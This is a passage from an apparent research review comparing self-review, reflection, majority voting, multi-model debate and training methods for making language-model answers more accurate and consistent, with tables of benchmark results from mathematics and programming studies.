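In the second phase, the model answered 9,000 new questions once each. A frozen copy of the first-phase model received each answer and a note of whether it was right, then computed its own probabilities for every token in the answer. Training then moved the answering model's probabilities towards the copy's, although the answering model received only the question. For wrong answers, the largest adjustments fell on a small share of the tokens. In one such answer, these tokens were part of a faulty argument from symmetry.

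Average accuracy on eight tests of mathematics and programming rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after the first phase and 60.3% after the second. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me start over" became more common in the first phase and then steadily rarer in the second. On AIME 2024, He and colleagues also asked each model for a separate revision of its first attempt:

| Model | Tokens in first attempt | First attempt correct (%) | Correct after revision (%) |
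|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,708 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 4,432 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| After first phase | 8,458 | 66.7 | 71.7 |
| After both phases | 3,518 | 68.3 | 73.6 |

The final model wrote less than half as much as the first-phase model and was right more often, which is good evidence that training can replace much of the visible review. But without the first phase, average accuracy reached only 51.4%, so the model apparently had to learn to revise in writing before it could learn to skip the written revision.

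A separate revision pass still added 5.3 points after both phases. The researchers told the model whether its first attempt was right, so this gain doesn't count against the training view the way a gain from unaided review would. The feedback made the model less likely to abandon a correct answer, so unaided review would probably add less. Some of the gain may also come just from retrying the questions it got wrong.

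These figures measure correctness, but the same experiment also gives a rough sign of consistency. He and colleagues report how often at least one of eight runs solves a problem. The gap between that figure and average accuracy is zero if the model solves each problem in all eight runs or in none. Across six mathematics tests, the gap was 18.6 points for the original model, 15.2 after both phases and 13.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning. So both kinds of training probably made runs more alike, and ordinary reinforcement learning seems to have done so more, although it raised accuracy less.

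In *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, having it answer each problem eight times. If at least two answers were right and four wrong, they showed the model a wrong solution alongside a right one. The model then wrote a new solution, keeping the wrong solution's reasoning up to the first mistake, briefly explaining what had gone wrong, and continuing correctly. The researchers trained the model on these "micro-reflective" solutions along with its ordinary answers. At test time, the model answered in a single pass with its thinking mode off.

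The direct solution rate is the share of correct answers that a model reaches without reflection. The effective reflection rate is the share of answers with attempted self-correction in which the model finds the error, diagnoses it accurately and ends with the right answer. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for ordinary reinforcement learning, then the percentage for training with the added solutions. HMMT is another mathematics competition.

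| Test | Accuracy | Direct solution rate | Effective reflection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.9 → 62.5 | 34.0 → 47.5 | 52.0 → 63.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 46.9 → 46.9 | 22.1 → 38.0 | 51.5 → 56.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 28.8 → 31.5 | 28.0 → 50.4 | 33.8 → 36.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that both first-pass reasoning and correction improved. The direct solution rate is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it is a share of correct answers and would rise if the model stopped adding pointless checks to answers it already had right. On AIME 2025, the rate rose by 15.9 points while accuracy did not change. Both rates also depend on how another model classifies reflection, and cover only problems that both models solved some of the time.

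The AIME 2025 result still suggests that a model can reach the same accuracy with less visible review, although 62% of the correct answers there contained some. Copying examples of good correction was not enough to improve accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on such solutions left accuracy on AIME 2024 at 30.6%, slightly below the starting 31.7%, whereas 200 steps of reinforcement learning that included them reached 46.7%.

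### Where the habit of reviewing comes from

DeepSeek's R1-Zero came to review its work through a kind of reinforcement learning that can strengthen a behavior only if the model already produces it occasionally, because the reward applies to answers the model has written. If a model reviews its work in one answer out of a thousand, a training run with 10,000 questions and 16 answers to each will produce about 160 answers that include a review. If those answers are right more often than the rest, training makes reviewing more common.

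Several findings fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly selects behavior the model already has. Silver and colleagues found that models without special reasoning training could already recover from inserted errors. In the experiment by He and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on the six mathematics tests from 48.1% to 51.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once in eight runs fell from 66.7% to 65.4%. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. He and colleagues call this sharpening, and cite Yue and colleagues (2025) for the view that it is typical of such training. This was a short training run on a small model, so it is poor evidence about what much longer training can create.

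Training that selects for the habit of review also does not guarantee that the model will be good at it. The revision pass corrected a net 2.7% of wrong answers in the original model, 4.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 15.0% after the phase that taught revision directly. Developers can therefore shape the skill through the amount and kind of reflection in the training examples, without relying on a reward to produce it.

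### Situations that training did not cover

Developers cannot foresee every misleading cue, and trained consistency may fail in cases the training examples do not cover. A model using self-review could in principle examine a situation that nobody anticipated, such as Herd's case of an agent with a new idea of what counts as a person.

The experiments partly support this objection. Consistency training did no better than the control at reducing the effect of option order, and helped only a little against flawed arguments. Chua and colleagues suspect that the order effect persisted because the prompt contains no misleading text for the model to learn to ignore. Training on a single version of the user's remark, rather than several, reduced the average improvement on untrained cues from 37% to 20%. Methods that train revision into the first attempt have so far relied on mathematics and programming,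 where a program can check the answers. They may also work poorly with long reasoning traces. When He and colleagues applied a related method to Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on during training, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 73.5% to 63.7%.

Defenders of training can reply that its effects did carry over to seven of the eight untrained cues, some of them quite unlike a user's suggestion. Pres and colleagues expect broader training to generalize further, much as training models on some instructions teaches them to follow others. Self-review can also fail in unfamiliar situations. For example, QwQ recovered from inserted errors much less often when another model had written the opening.

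Chua and colleagues did not test whether review removes the order effect that remained after training. Rereading alone may not remove it, because a review of one answer, like a reward for one answer, can miss a preference for whichever option comes first. The model's reasoning may contain no sign of that preference. To find it, the model would have to answer again with the options reversed and compare the results.

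## The case that extra attempts, not review, make answers consistent

The extra-attempts view also relies on answering again and comparing the results. The tokens used for review could instead go to fresh, independent attempts at the question, followed by a majority vote. If voting does as well as review with the same number of tokens, the gains from review probably come from the extra computation rather than from the model catching its own errors.

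### The arithmetic of voting

The imagined refund agent approves a refund with probability 0.6 and denies it with probability 0.4. If it decides by a vote of five independent attempts, it approves whenever at least three of them do:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683

Two separate votes of five agree with probability 0.683² + 0.317², or about 0.57. More votes raise the agreement rate further:

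| Attempts in each vote | Chance that the more common answer wins | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Voting takes fewer attempts to make answers consistent when the model favors one answer more strongly. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, taking the majority of five votes raises the agreement rate from 0.68 to 0.89.

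Voting raises the agreement rate in the table by the same amount whether or not the more common answer is right. If the agent should deny the refund, a single attempt is right 40% of the time, a vote of five 32% and a vote of 25 only 15%. Training that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer has the same problem. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), such training can work when a model's errors are few and specific to particular questions, but should fail on widely held misconceptions. Where it works, it mainly makes the model more likely to give its majority answer in a single attempt, so training can provide the benefit of voting without a vote.

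Voting can even make a model less consistent between framings. Suppose the agent approves with probability 0.6 when the customer is polite and 0.4 when the customer is rude. Single decisions on the two requests match 48% of the time, but votes of five match 43% and votes of 25 match 26%, because voting makes the answer that each framing favors more likely. Mixing framings within one vote would avoid this, but only for framings someone has thought to include.

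There is direct evidence that voting across repeated runs helps. In *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, Wang and Wang (2025) used 50 independent runs across five finance and accounting tasks and found that combining three to five runs "dramatically" improved consistency. But voting adds little when runs already agree. In a pilot for *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), agreement between ten runs was generally high, and voting raised accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points on average.

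### How Self-Refine and Reflexion work

Two methods from 2023 became standard examples of self-review. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes an answer, criticizes it, and rewrites it using the criticism. It repeats this up to four times, with access to its earlier drafts and criticisms. For example, it criticized a program for being slow because it added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, then replaced the loop with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

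The method worked well on open-ended tasks such as dialogue, where GPT-4's preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. In mathematics, GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The method was weakest at finding errors, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good.

Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the gains came just from producing more outputs. Human judges preferred the refined output to all four ordinary ChatGPT samples. This is good evidence for review on open-ended tasks, although the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation. Each refinement cycle takes two calls to the model, so one refined output can take more calls than four samples.

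*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for agents that can try a task repeatedly. An evaluator judges each attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The software then resets the task, and the model tries again with up to three recent reflections in its context. In a simulated household, with tasks such as chilling a tomato in the fridge, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

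In some of these experiments, the evaluator had information that a model reviewing its own work would lack. On questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the software compared each answer with the correct one and allowed a retry only if the answer was wrong, so review could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Retries without reflection solved none of the questions that the first attempt had missed, which counts against the extra-attempts view. Reflection also scored 8 points higher than only showing the model its latest attempt.

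### Review and voting at equal cost

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared these methods with voting using equal compute. Junlin Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 and found that voting often did better, but they used only 100 questions per dataset and ran no significance tests. Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. No method had access to the correct answers.

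Two of the seven methods, a single worked solution and a solution written after a plan, involved no review. The other five were Self-Refine with three rounds, Reflexion as published, a forced version that always retried three times, debate between three copies of the model, and best-of-N, in which the model picks one of its eight answers. Mirzaei ran all seven methods on the two smaller models and four of them on the largest, which gives 36 comparisons.

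Mirzaei generated 16 independent solutions to each question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them, recording how often the majority answer was right and how many tokens each set had used. This gave a curve of voting accuracy against tokens used. Mirzaei then compared each review method's accuracy with that of voting at the same number of tokens, counting those used for every critique, reflection and check. On MATH-500, for example, Self-Refine with the largest model used 2,627 tokens per question, enough for about five independent solutions. It scored 66.7%, while voting scored 73.0% with the same number of tokens.

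The table shows how far each method's accuracy fell below voting, in percentage points.

| Model and test | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-N | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 6.3 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 5.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 14.1 | 2.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 3.6 | 5.5 | 2.6 | – |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 2.4 | – |

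No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse than voting after a correction for testing several methods on the same model and test, and two of those results held after a correction across all 36. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-N scored lower than voting in all 18 of their comparisons. Those comparisons are not independent, because they share questions and voting curves. Mirzaei also chose this grouping after seeing the results.

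Self-Refine scored the same as a single worked solution in five of the six settings. Both started from a greedy attempt, so three rounds of criticism and rewriting apparently produced no net gain in those five.

Reflexion never retried on the smallest model, because the model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions. The method was therefore a single attempt followed by a useless check, and it looked good at equal compute only because it used so little. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it stopped after the first attempt on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 questions. Reporting accuracy alone would not show how often Reflexion stopped without retrying.

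A limit of 1,024 tokens per call probably favored voting. Some MATH-500 solutions reached the limit before giving an answer, which ruins a single attempt but may not change a vote. Mirzaei repeated the analysis on questions where every method had produced a readable answer. On the largest model, Self-Refine's shortfall on MATH-500 shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while best-of-N moved to 2.7 points above voting. These questions were easier than average, so neither analysis is clearly correct.

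The experiment also measured accuracy, not consistency. Mirzaei ran Self-Refine and both versions of Reflexion with greedy decoding. Repeated runs then mostly give the same answer even without review, so the results can't show whether review makes sampled answers agree more often.

### Choosing against counting

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because the same eight solutions can be used to compare the model's choice with a simple count of the answers. Only the way of picking the answer changes.

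| Model and test | Model chooses (% correct) | Most common answer (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Counting was significantly better for the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, the gap shrank to 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

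Mirzaei argues that the gap shrank because the largest model usually chose the majority answer, not because it had become good at overruling it. On GSM8K, the smallest model departed from the majority on 30 questions and the largest on 8. When a model departed from the majority and exactly one of the two answers was right, it was usually the majority's. But the percentages imply only 11 such questions for the largest model across both tests, of which it got 3 right. That is too few questions to predict what larger models would do.

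Part of the problem was position bias. The smallest model picked the first solution about three quarters of the time. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) also finds that models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning. Mirzaei's prompt told the model to reply with only the number of its choice, so the model wrote no review. It might have chosen better if it had reasoned first.

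### Revising or starting afresh with larger models

Larger reasoning models can also do worse when they revise than when they start over. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models derived from DeepSeek-R1 in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. The models either made independent attempts or wrote a chain of solutions in which they could see their earlier ones. Voting among independent attempts gave better results on AIME 2025. Within the chains, the prompt "Please re-answer." worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its previous response.

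The gap seemed to arise because the models copied their earlier solutions and thought less when revising. In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave the answer 147 twice in a row, with nearly the same argument, to a problem whose answer is 735. Copying makes answers agree within a chain, but it does little to raise the agreement rate because two chains that start from different answers can keep them. Longer inputs did not explain the gap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well on programming questions with up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of them. Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, not tokens. Since the models thought less when revising, the gap might be smaller if both methods used the same number of tokens.

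In *The Sequential Edge*, by contrast, Sharma and Chopra (2025) found that revising beat voting in 43 of 45 comparisons with the same token limit, across five models and three tests. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six rounds of revision and 30.0% with a vote among six answers.

That gain may come more from extra tokens than from review. Each attempt or round could use at most 4,096 tokens. An independent attempt had to solve the whole problem within that limit, but a revising model could build on its earlier work and was prompted to continue its analysis as well as look for errors. Gu and colleagues allowed their models many more tokens. The conflict between the two studies suggests that a vote over independent attempts is a fair comparison only if each attempt has enough tokens to finish.

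### Debate between copies of a model

In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the discussion does not on average raise a copy's chance of being right.

Their model represents a copy's belief as counts. Suppose a copy starts with three counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds one count for each. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so the counts become six and four, and the probability stays at 0.6. In a particular debate it might see four right answers and move to 0.7, or two and move to 0.5, but these changes cancel out on average. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale:

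E[pₜ | previous round] = pₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the copy's chance of answering correctly after round t. The result requires each copy to hear from copies that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Another assumption is that each copy counts answers without weighing the arguments for them, and much of the conclusion follows directly from this.

The experiments support this. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B that voted without debating averaged 76.9% across seven tests, compared with 73.8% for the best of nine forms of debate and 72.1% for a single copy. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%. But debate beat voting on some tests, including commonsense questions with Qwen.

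Debate may do worse than voting because the copies influence each other, which leaves fewer independent answers in the final vote. After two rounds in Mirzaei's experiment, all three copies agreed on 48% to 91% of the questions, depending on the setting. But unanimity within one debate does not imply a high agreement rate, since a second debate on the same question could end in a different answer.

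Debate can help if right answers carry more weight than wrong ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that, in theory, this happens when copies report their confidence and the more confident ones are more often right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports that training can have a similar effect by improving how models criticize the answers they read.

### Trained verifiers and the limits of voting

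Training can also make a model better than majority voting at choosing among its own answers. In *PAG* (2025), models trained to check their own work beat majority voting by about 1% on MATH-500 and 1.5% on AIME 2024. Mirzaei takes such results as a sign that training, rather than checking by itself, makes a verifier useful.

Improving on voting can take a lot of computation, even with a trained verifier. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out checks of its own solutions. They allowed twice as many tokens for a check as for a solution, so one solution with 32 checks took as much computation as 65 unchecked solutions. The verifier needed 8 times as much computation as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. It helped most on hard problems, where the right answer may be too rare to win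 a vote.

These comparisons mostly use tasks with short answers that a program can check, and such tasks suit voting. Two good summaries of an article will rarely be identical, so there may be no most common answer. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping answers by similarity of meaning, but someone must then decide how close two meanings must be to count as the same answer. Voting can also discard a reasonable minority reading, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns in the case of labeling texts.

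Irreversible actions also limit the use of extra attempts. The refund agent could vote on whether to approve a refund before paying it, but it could not pay five times and keep the most common result. Reflexion has the same limitation because it resets the task after each failure. In a long task, an agent would have to vote before each irreversible step, and votes on proposed steps may be as hard to count as votes on summaries. Reviewing a single proposed step requires neither a reset nor matching answers.

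## Whether review inside a reasoning trace changes the answer

Review can make a model's answers more consistent only if it sometimes changes them. If the model keeps its first candidate answer in every run, its final answers vary between runs as much as the first ones did.

The share of answers that review changes also limits how much it can affect consistency. Call this share c. Review can make two runs agree when they would have differed, or differ when they would have agreed, only by changing the answer in at least one of them. On any one question, the agreement rate therefore moves by at most:

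1 − (1 − c)²

If review changes a fraction c of the answers, the agreement rate can rise or fall by slightly less than 2c at most. For example, if review changes 5% of the answers, the limit is about 0.10.

### How often review changes a candidate answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often models change an answer they have already reached. Eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, solved problems from five mathematics tests and produced 3,427 traces each. A separate language model then recorded every line in each trace that stated an answer or was within one trivial step of it, such as reducing a fraction. Human checkers accepted 94% of the 426 candidate answers it found in a sample of 100 traces.

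Kang and colleagues count everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. They sort each move from one candidate to the next into one of five types: a right answer stays right, a wrong answer stays the same, a wrong answer becomes right, a wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer, or a right answer becomes wrong. Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong one.

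Reflection took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easier problems. Magistral Small stated an answer about nine times per trace on MATH-500 and about four times on the much harder AIME 2024. On MATH-500, it used 3,547 tokens to reach the first answer and 5,936 afterwards.

Kang and colleagues also trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and it wrote 29.9% fewer tokens. The loss of 3.8 points is close to the 3.5 points by which its final answers beat its first ones, so the two results support each other. However, the detector probably stopped some traces too early, because Qwen3-8B scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 when stopped, while 81.7% of its first answers in the original traces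 were right.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an even smaller effect. Checking after an initial answer corrected only five of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. For QwQ, checking corrected no wrong answers and made three right answers wrong.

### What models learn from traces that contain review

If review changes so few answers, it is puzzling that models improve so much when they train on long traces full of it. Kang and colleagues investigated this by varying how much review the training traces contained. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended with the correct answer and had stated it more than six times. They cut the traces after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the model that wrote each trace give a final answer from that point.

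This produced six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because traces with less review are shorter, the set cut at the first answer covered 6,754 questions, while the set cut at the sixth covered 3,405. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set. The table shows, in percentage points, how much better the models did after training on the set with the most review than on the set with the least.

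| Source of the training traces | Total gain | From better first answers | From later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Most of the gain came from better first answers. Models trained on Qwen3-8B's traces also learned to write 5,636 more tokens of review per problem, but the extra review added only 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that the later parts of a trace contain several routes to the same answer, and that learning from this variety helps the model on new problems.

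The result supports the training view, because the benefit appeared before the trained models had reviewed any answer. But the useful training material was review written by another model, much as He and colleagues needed written revisions before they could train revision into first attempts. The 0.3 points are also only the increase in review's contribution, not the total. The experiment measured accuracy, not consistency.

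Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of later review grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

Training on more examples of successful correction did not help. Kang and colleagues built five training sets from about 6,000 problems, with the share of traces containing a correction ranging from none to all. Accuracy varied by at most 1.7 points, with no clear trend. The chance that a right candidate answer followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%.

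Other studies have also trained models to revise better, including *Double-Checker* and work by He and colleagues. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports better correction after training on selected critiques and rewarding effective reflection, although a model with 1.5 billion parameters gained little. Perhaps a model needs examples that explain what went wrong, or a reward for fixing it, which ordinary traces that happen to contain a correction don't provide.

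### Counting reviews and counting rescued answers

Review can correct a sizeable share of wrong answers even though few reviews are corrections. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, gets 80 right with its first answer, and writes five reviews in each trace. If it corrects 4 of the 20 wrong answers, only 0.8% of its 500 reviews are corrections, but it has corrected 20% of its wrong answers.

Accuracies reported by Kang and colleagues make it possible to calculate the net share of first-answer errors that later review removed:

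| Test | Qwen3-8B, first → final accuracy (%) | Errors removed | DeepSeek-R1-0528, first → final accuracy (%) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 → 82.1 | 2% | 89.6 → 90.0 | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 → 70.8 | 9% | 85.8 → 86.2 | 3% |
| AMC | 91.6 → 92.8 | 14% | 96.4 → 95.8 | −17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 → 80.3 | 28% | 78.4 → 82.6 | 19% |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 → 97.4 | 67% | 95.2 → 98.4 | 67% |

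Review removed two thirds of the errors on MATH-500 but almost none on the AIME problems. The MATH-500 reduction is much larger than one would expect from the figure "under 2% of reflections".

Some of the MATH-500 gain may be measurement error. If the extracting model mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the real answer that followed would look like a correction. Human checkers rejected about 6% of the extracted candidates, and only 7.8% of Qwen3-8B's first answers on MATH-500 were wrong, so a few such mistakes would matter. When the detector stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, the model scored 94.4% on MATH-500, compared with 92.2% for the extracted first answers. Using the 94.4% figure, review removed a little over half of the errors.

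Net gains also understate how many answers changed, because corrections and spoiled answers cancel out. If each of five reviews had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, 23% of traces would contain at least one change. The number of answers that end up different limits how far review can move the agreement rate, but Kang and colleagues do not report that number.

Review changes more answers in some other tasks. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 recent models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the placement of characters stand for a word or phrase. They compared the first and final answers within each trace. Repair rates ranged from 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 22.8% for Qwen 3.8 Max, and the models changed between 0% and 11.1% of their correct first answers to wrong ones.

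Accuracy for Qwen 3.8 Max rose from 50.0% to 58.4%, and about 14% of its answers switched between right and wrong. The agreement rate could therefore have changed by as much as about 0.27, although Guo and colleagues did not measure it. Their figures for some closed models are less informative. For example, the recorded traces of GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only about 105 characters, so its reasoning may have included discarded answers that the traces don't show.

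### Revision before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' count leaves out revision that happens before the first candidate answer. A model may try a substitution, reject it as unhelpful, and start again before it has any answer. Kang and colleagues count this explicit review as forward reasoning. Hard problems leave plenty of room for it. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 12,254 tokens before its first answer and 3,705 after it.

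Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, track how likely a model would be to give the right answer if it stopped at each point in its reasoning. In traces that reach the right answer, this probability often jumps. A "wait" before the jump usually introduces a new idea or questions the current approach, while one after it usually rechecks an answer the model has already settled on. Counting how often a model writes "wait" is therefore a poor way to tell what its reviews do.

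Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked for self-correction anywhere in a trace. They had GPT-4o label nine kinds of behavior in 15,282 traces, which came from 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on six tests, three of them with images. For each behavior they calculated:

lift = P(correct | behavior present) − P(correct | behavior absent)

Reasoning training greatly increased self-correction, which appeared in roughly 21% to 55% of traces from models trained to reason at length and 3% to 15% of traces from comparison models. But self-correction was only modestly linked to correct answers, with a lift of 12.4 points on the text tests and 20.1 on the image tests. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning had a much stronger link, with lifts of 79.6 and 72.2 points, yet reasoning training barely made it more common.

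The very high figures for confidence may be inflated. GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labeling, so it may have been more likely to call a model's confidence justified when the answer was right. On the text tests, 99.6% of the traces with this label had correct answers.

The modest lift of self-correction could also understate a real benefit, because models mostly correct themselves after something has gone wrong. Among traces with at least one detected failure, such as an invalid inference, those with self-correction were 39 points more accurate. Nyandwi and colleagues also generated eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems with Qwen3-4B. On the same problem, traces with self-correction were right more often than traces without it, by 27 points in the thinking version of the model and 8 in the ordinary version. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain these gaps.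 The comparison still does not show that self-correction caused the better answers, and Nyandwi and colleagues warn against interpreting lift as a causal effect.

The benefit of self-correction may shrink as models improve. In a series of image models tested on mathematics, the gain from self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, although the largest thinking model corrected itself in 61.3% of responses. Models can also learn to correct themselves by imitating examples alone. After supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning, the thinking version of OLMo-3 7B corrected itself in 34.5% of traces, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version.

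d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, found the opposite association. They searched more than a million traces for places where a model dropped its strategy and took up another, and found such shifts in about 6.3%. On MATH-500, their smallest model was right in 14% of traces with a shift and 33% without one. Accuracy was still about 8 points lower with a shift after they allowed for differences between problems. They looked only for changes of strategy, which may be a sign of deeper trouble than the smaller corrections that Nyandwi and colleagues included.

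Such associations are a poor guide to what review does. In their own follow-up, the same model answered each question again with an added cue to reconsider, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 paired answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. Some of these changes may come simply from sampling a second answer. Still, reconsidering can help a model even if the traces in which it does so unprompted tend to be bad.

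Some written revision seems to reflect what happens inside the model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a model's final answer from its internal activity. Backtracking and similar turns appeared about twice as often in traces where the probe was not confident throughout. Training can also produce a model that revises its answers silently. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a model that reasons in internal steps it does not write out. In 32% of cases, the model favored one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases.

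### What sets off a review

Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, trace much unnecessary review to a guess that the model forms as soon as it reads the question. They measured this guess by making models answer 64 times without reasoning, then compared those answers with the one each model gave after reasoning. Reasoning was 21% to 43% longer when the guess and the later answer were further apart. The models needed about as many tokens to reach their first answer in both cases, so question difficulty does not seem to explain the extra length. In one letter-counting task, DeepSeek-R1 guessed 2, then correctly reasoned that the answer was 3, but kept rechecking.

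To test for a causal effect, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from a 14-billion-parameter model's context once it had reached an answer. The model then had only its own reasoning to go on. It wrote 31% to 53% less after that point, and accuracy held up:

| Test | Accuracy with question kept (%) | Accuracy with question removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 93.8 | 93.2 |
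| Letter counting, Chinese | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| KnowLogic (logic puzzles) | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 46.7 |

The AIME gains amount to one and three problems out of 30. The gains on the harder tests came largely from runs that would otherwise have repeated themselves without finishing. In a second experiment, Dang and colleagues trained the model to make particular guesses. Wrong guesses led to more excess review and accurate ones to less.

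On AIME 2024, each of the three models guessed correctly at most 3.3% of the time, so a conflict between the guess and the reasoned answer is almost no evidence that the reasoned answer is wrong. If such conflicts set off many reviews, models will use a lot of text to recheck answers that are already right, which fits the high share of confirmations Kang and colleagues found.

Training also does little to make a model stop reasoning. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that, in their model of training, no finite expected stopping time is optimal if the reward ignores length. Intuitively, another check might help and carries no penalty. They also cut correct traces from four models at successive points and forced an answer each time. On average, the models could still answer correctly without the last 61% to 93% of their steps. When GPT-4o mini read the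 same partial traces and gave the answer, the figure was only 31% to 60%, so the models' own results partly reflect their ability to solve the problems without the trace.

### How far the opening settles the answer

If text after the first answer changes little, most differences between runs must arise earlier. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 traces from a 7-billion-parameter model for each of 38 AIME questions it sometimes got right. They also made the model give an answer after the first reasoning step. When that early answer was right, the full trace reached the correct answer 79.7% of the time, compared with 39.7% when it was wrong. On the hardest questions, the figures were 56.7% and 14.0%.

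A wrong answer at that stage may mean only that the model has not finished working, so the 39.7% includes ordinary progress as well as recovery from mistakes. Differences in question difficulty may also still explain some of the gap, since Liao and colleagues grouped the questions into only three difficulty levels.

They also gave models a correct solution with the final number changed by 1 or 10, followed by the word "Alternatively". The 7-billion-parameter model reached the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the number was unaltered. Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell only from 100% to 78.7%. Strong models can therefore often correct a wrong answer in their own context, at least when correct working accompanies it and a cue prompts them to reconsider.

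The first word of a reasoning trace can affect whether a model reviews its work. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that opening a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" consistently led to backtracking, longer responses and better results in mathematics. Backtracking also improved results on arithmetic with altered rules but worsened them on factual questions. The software samples the first word like any other, so two runs of the same model may differ in how much they review.

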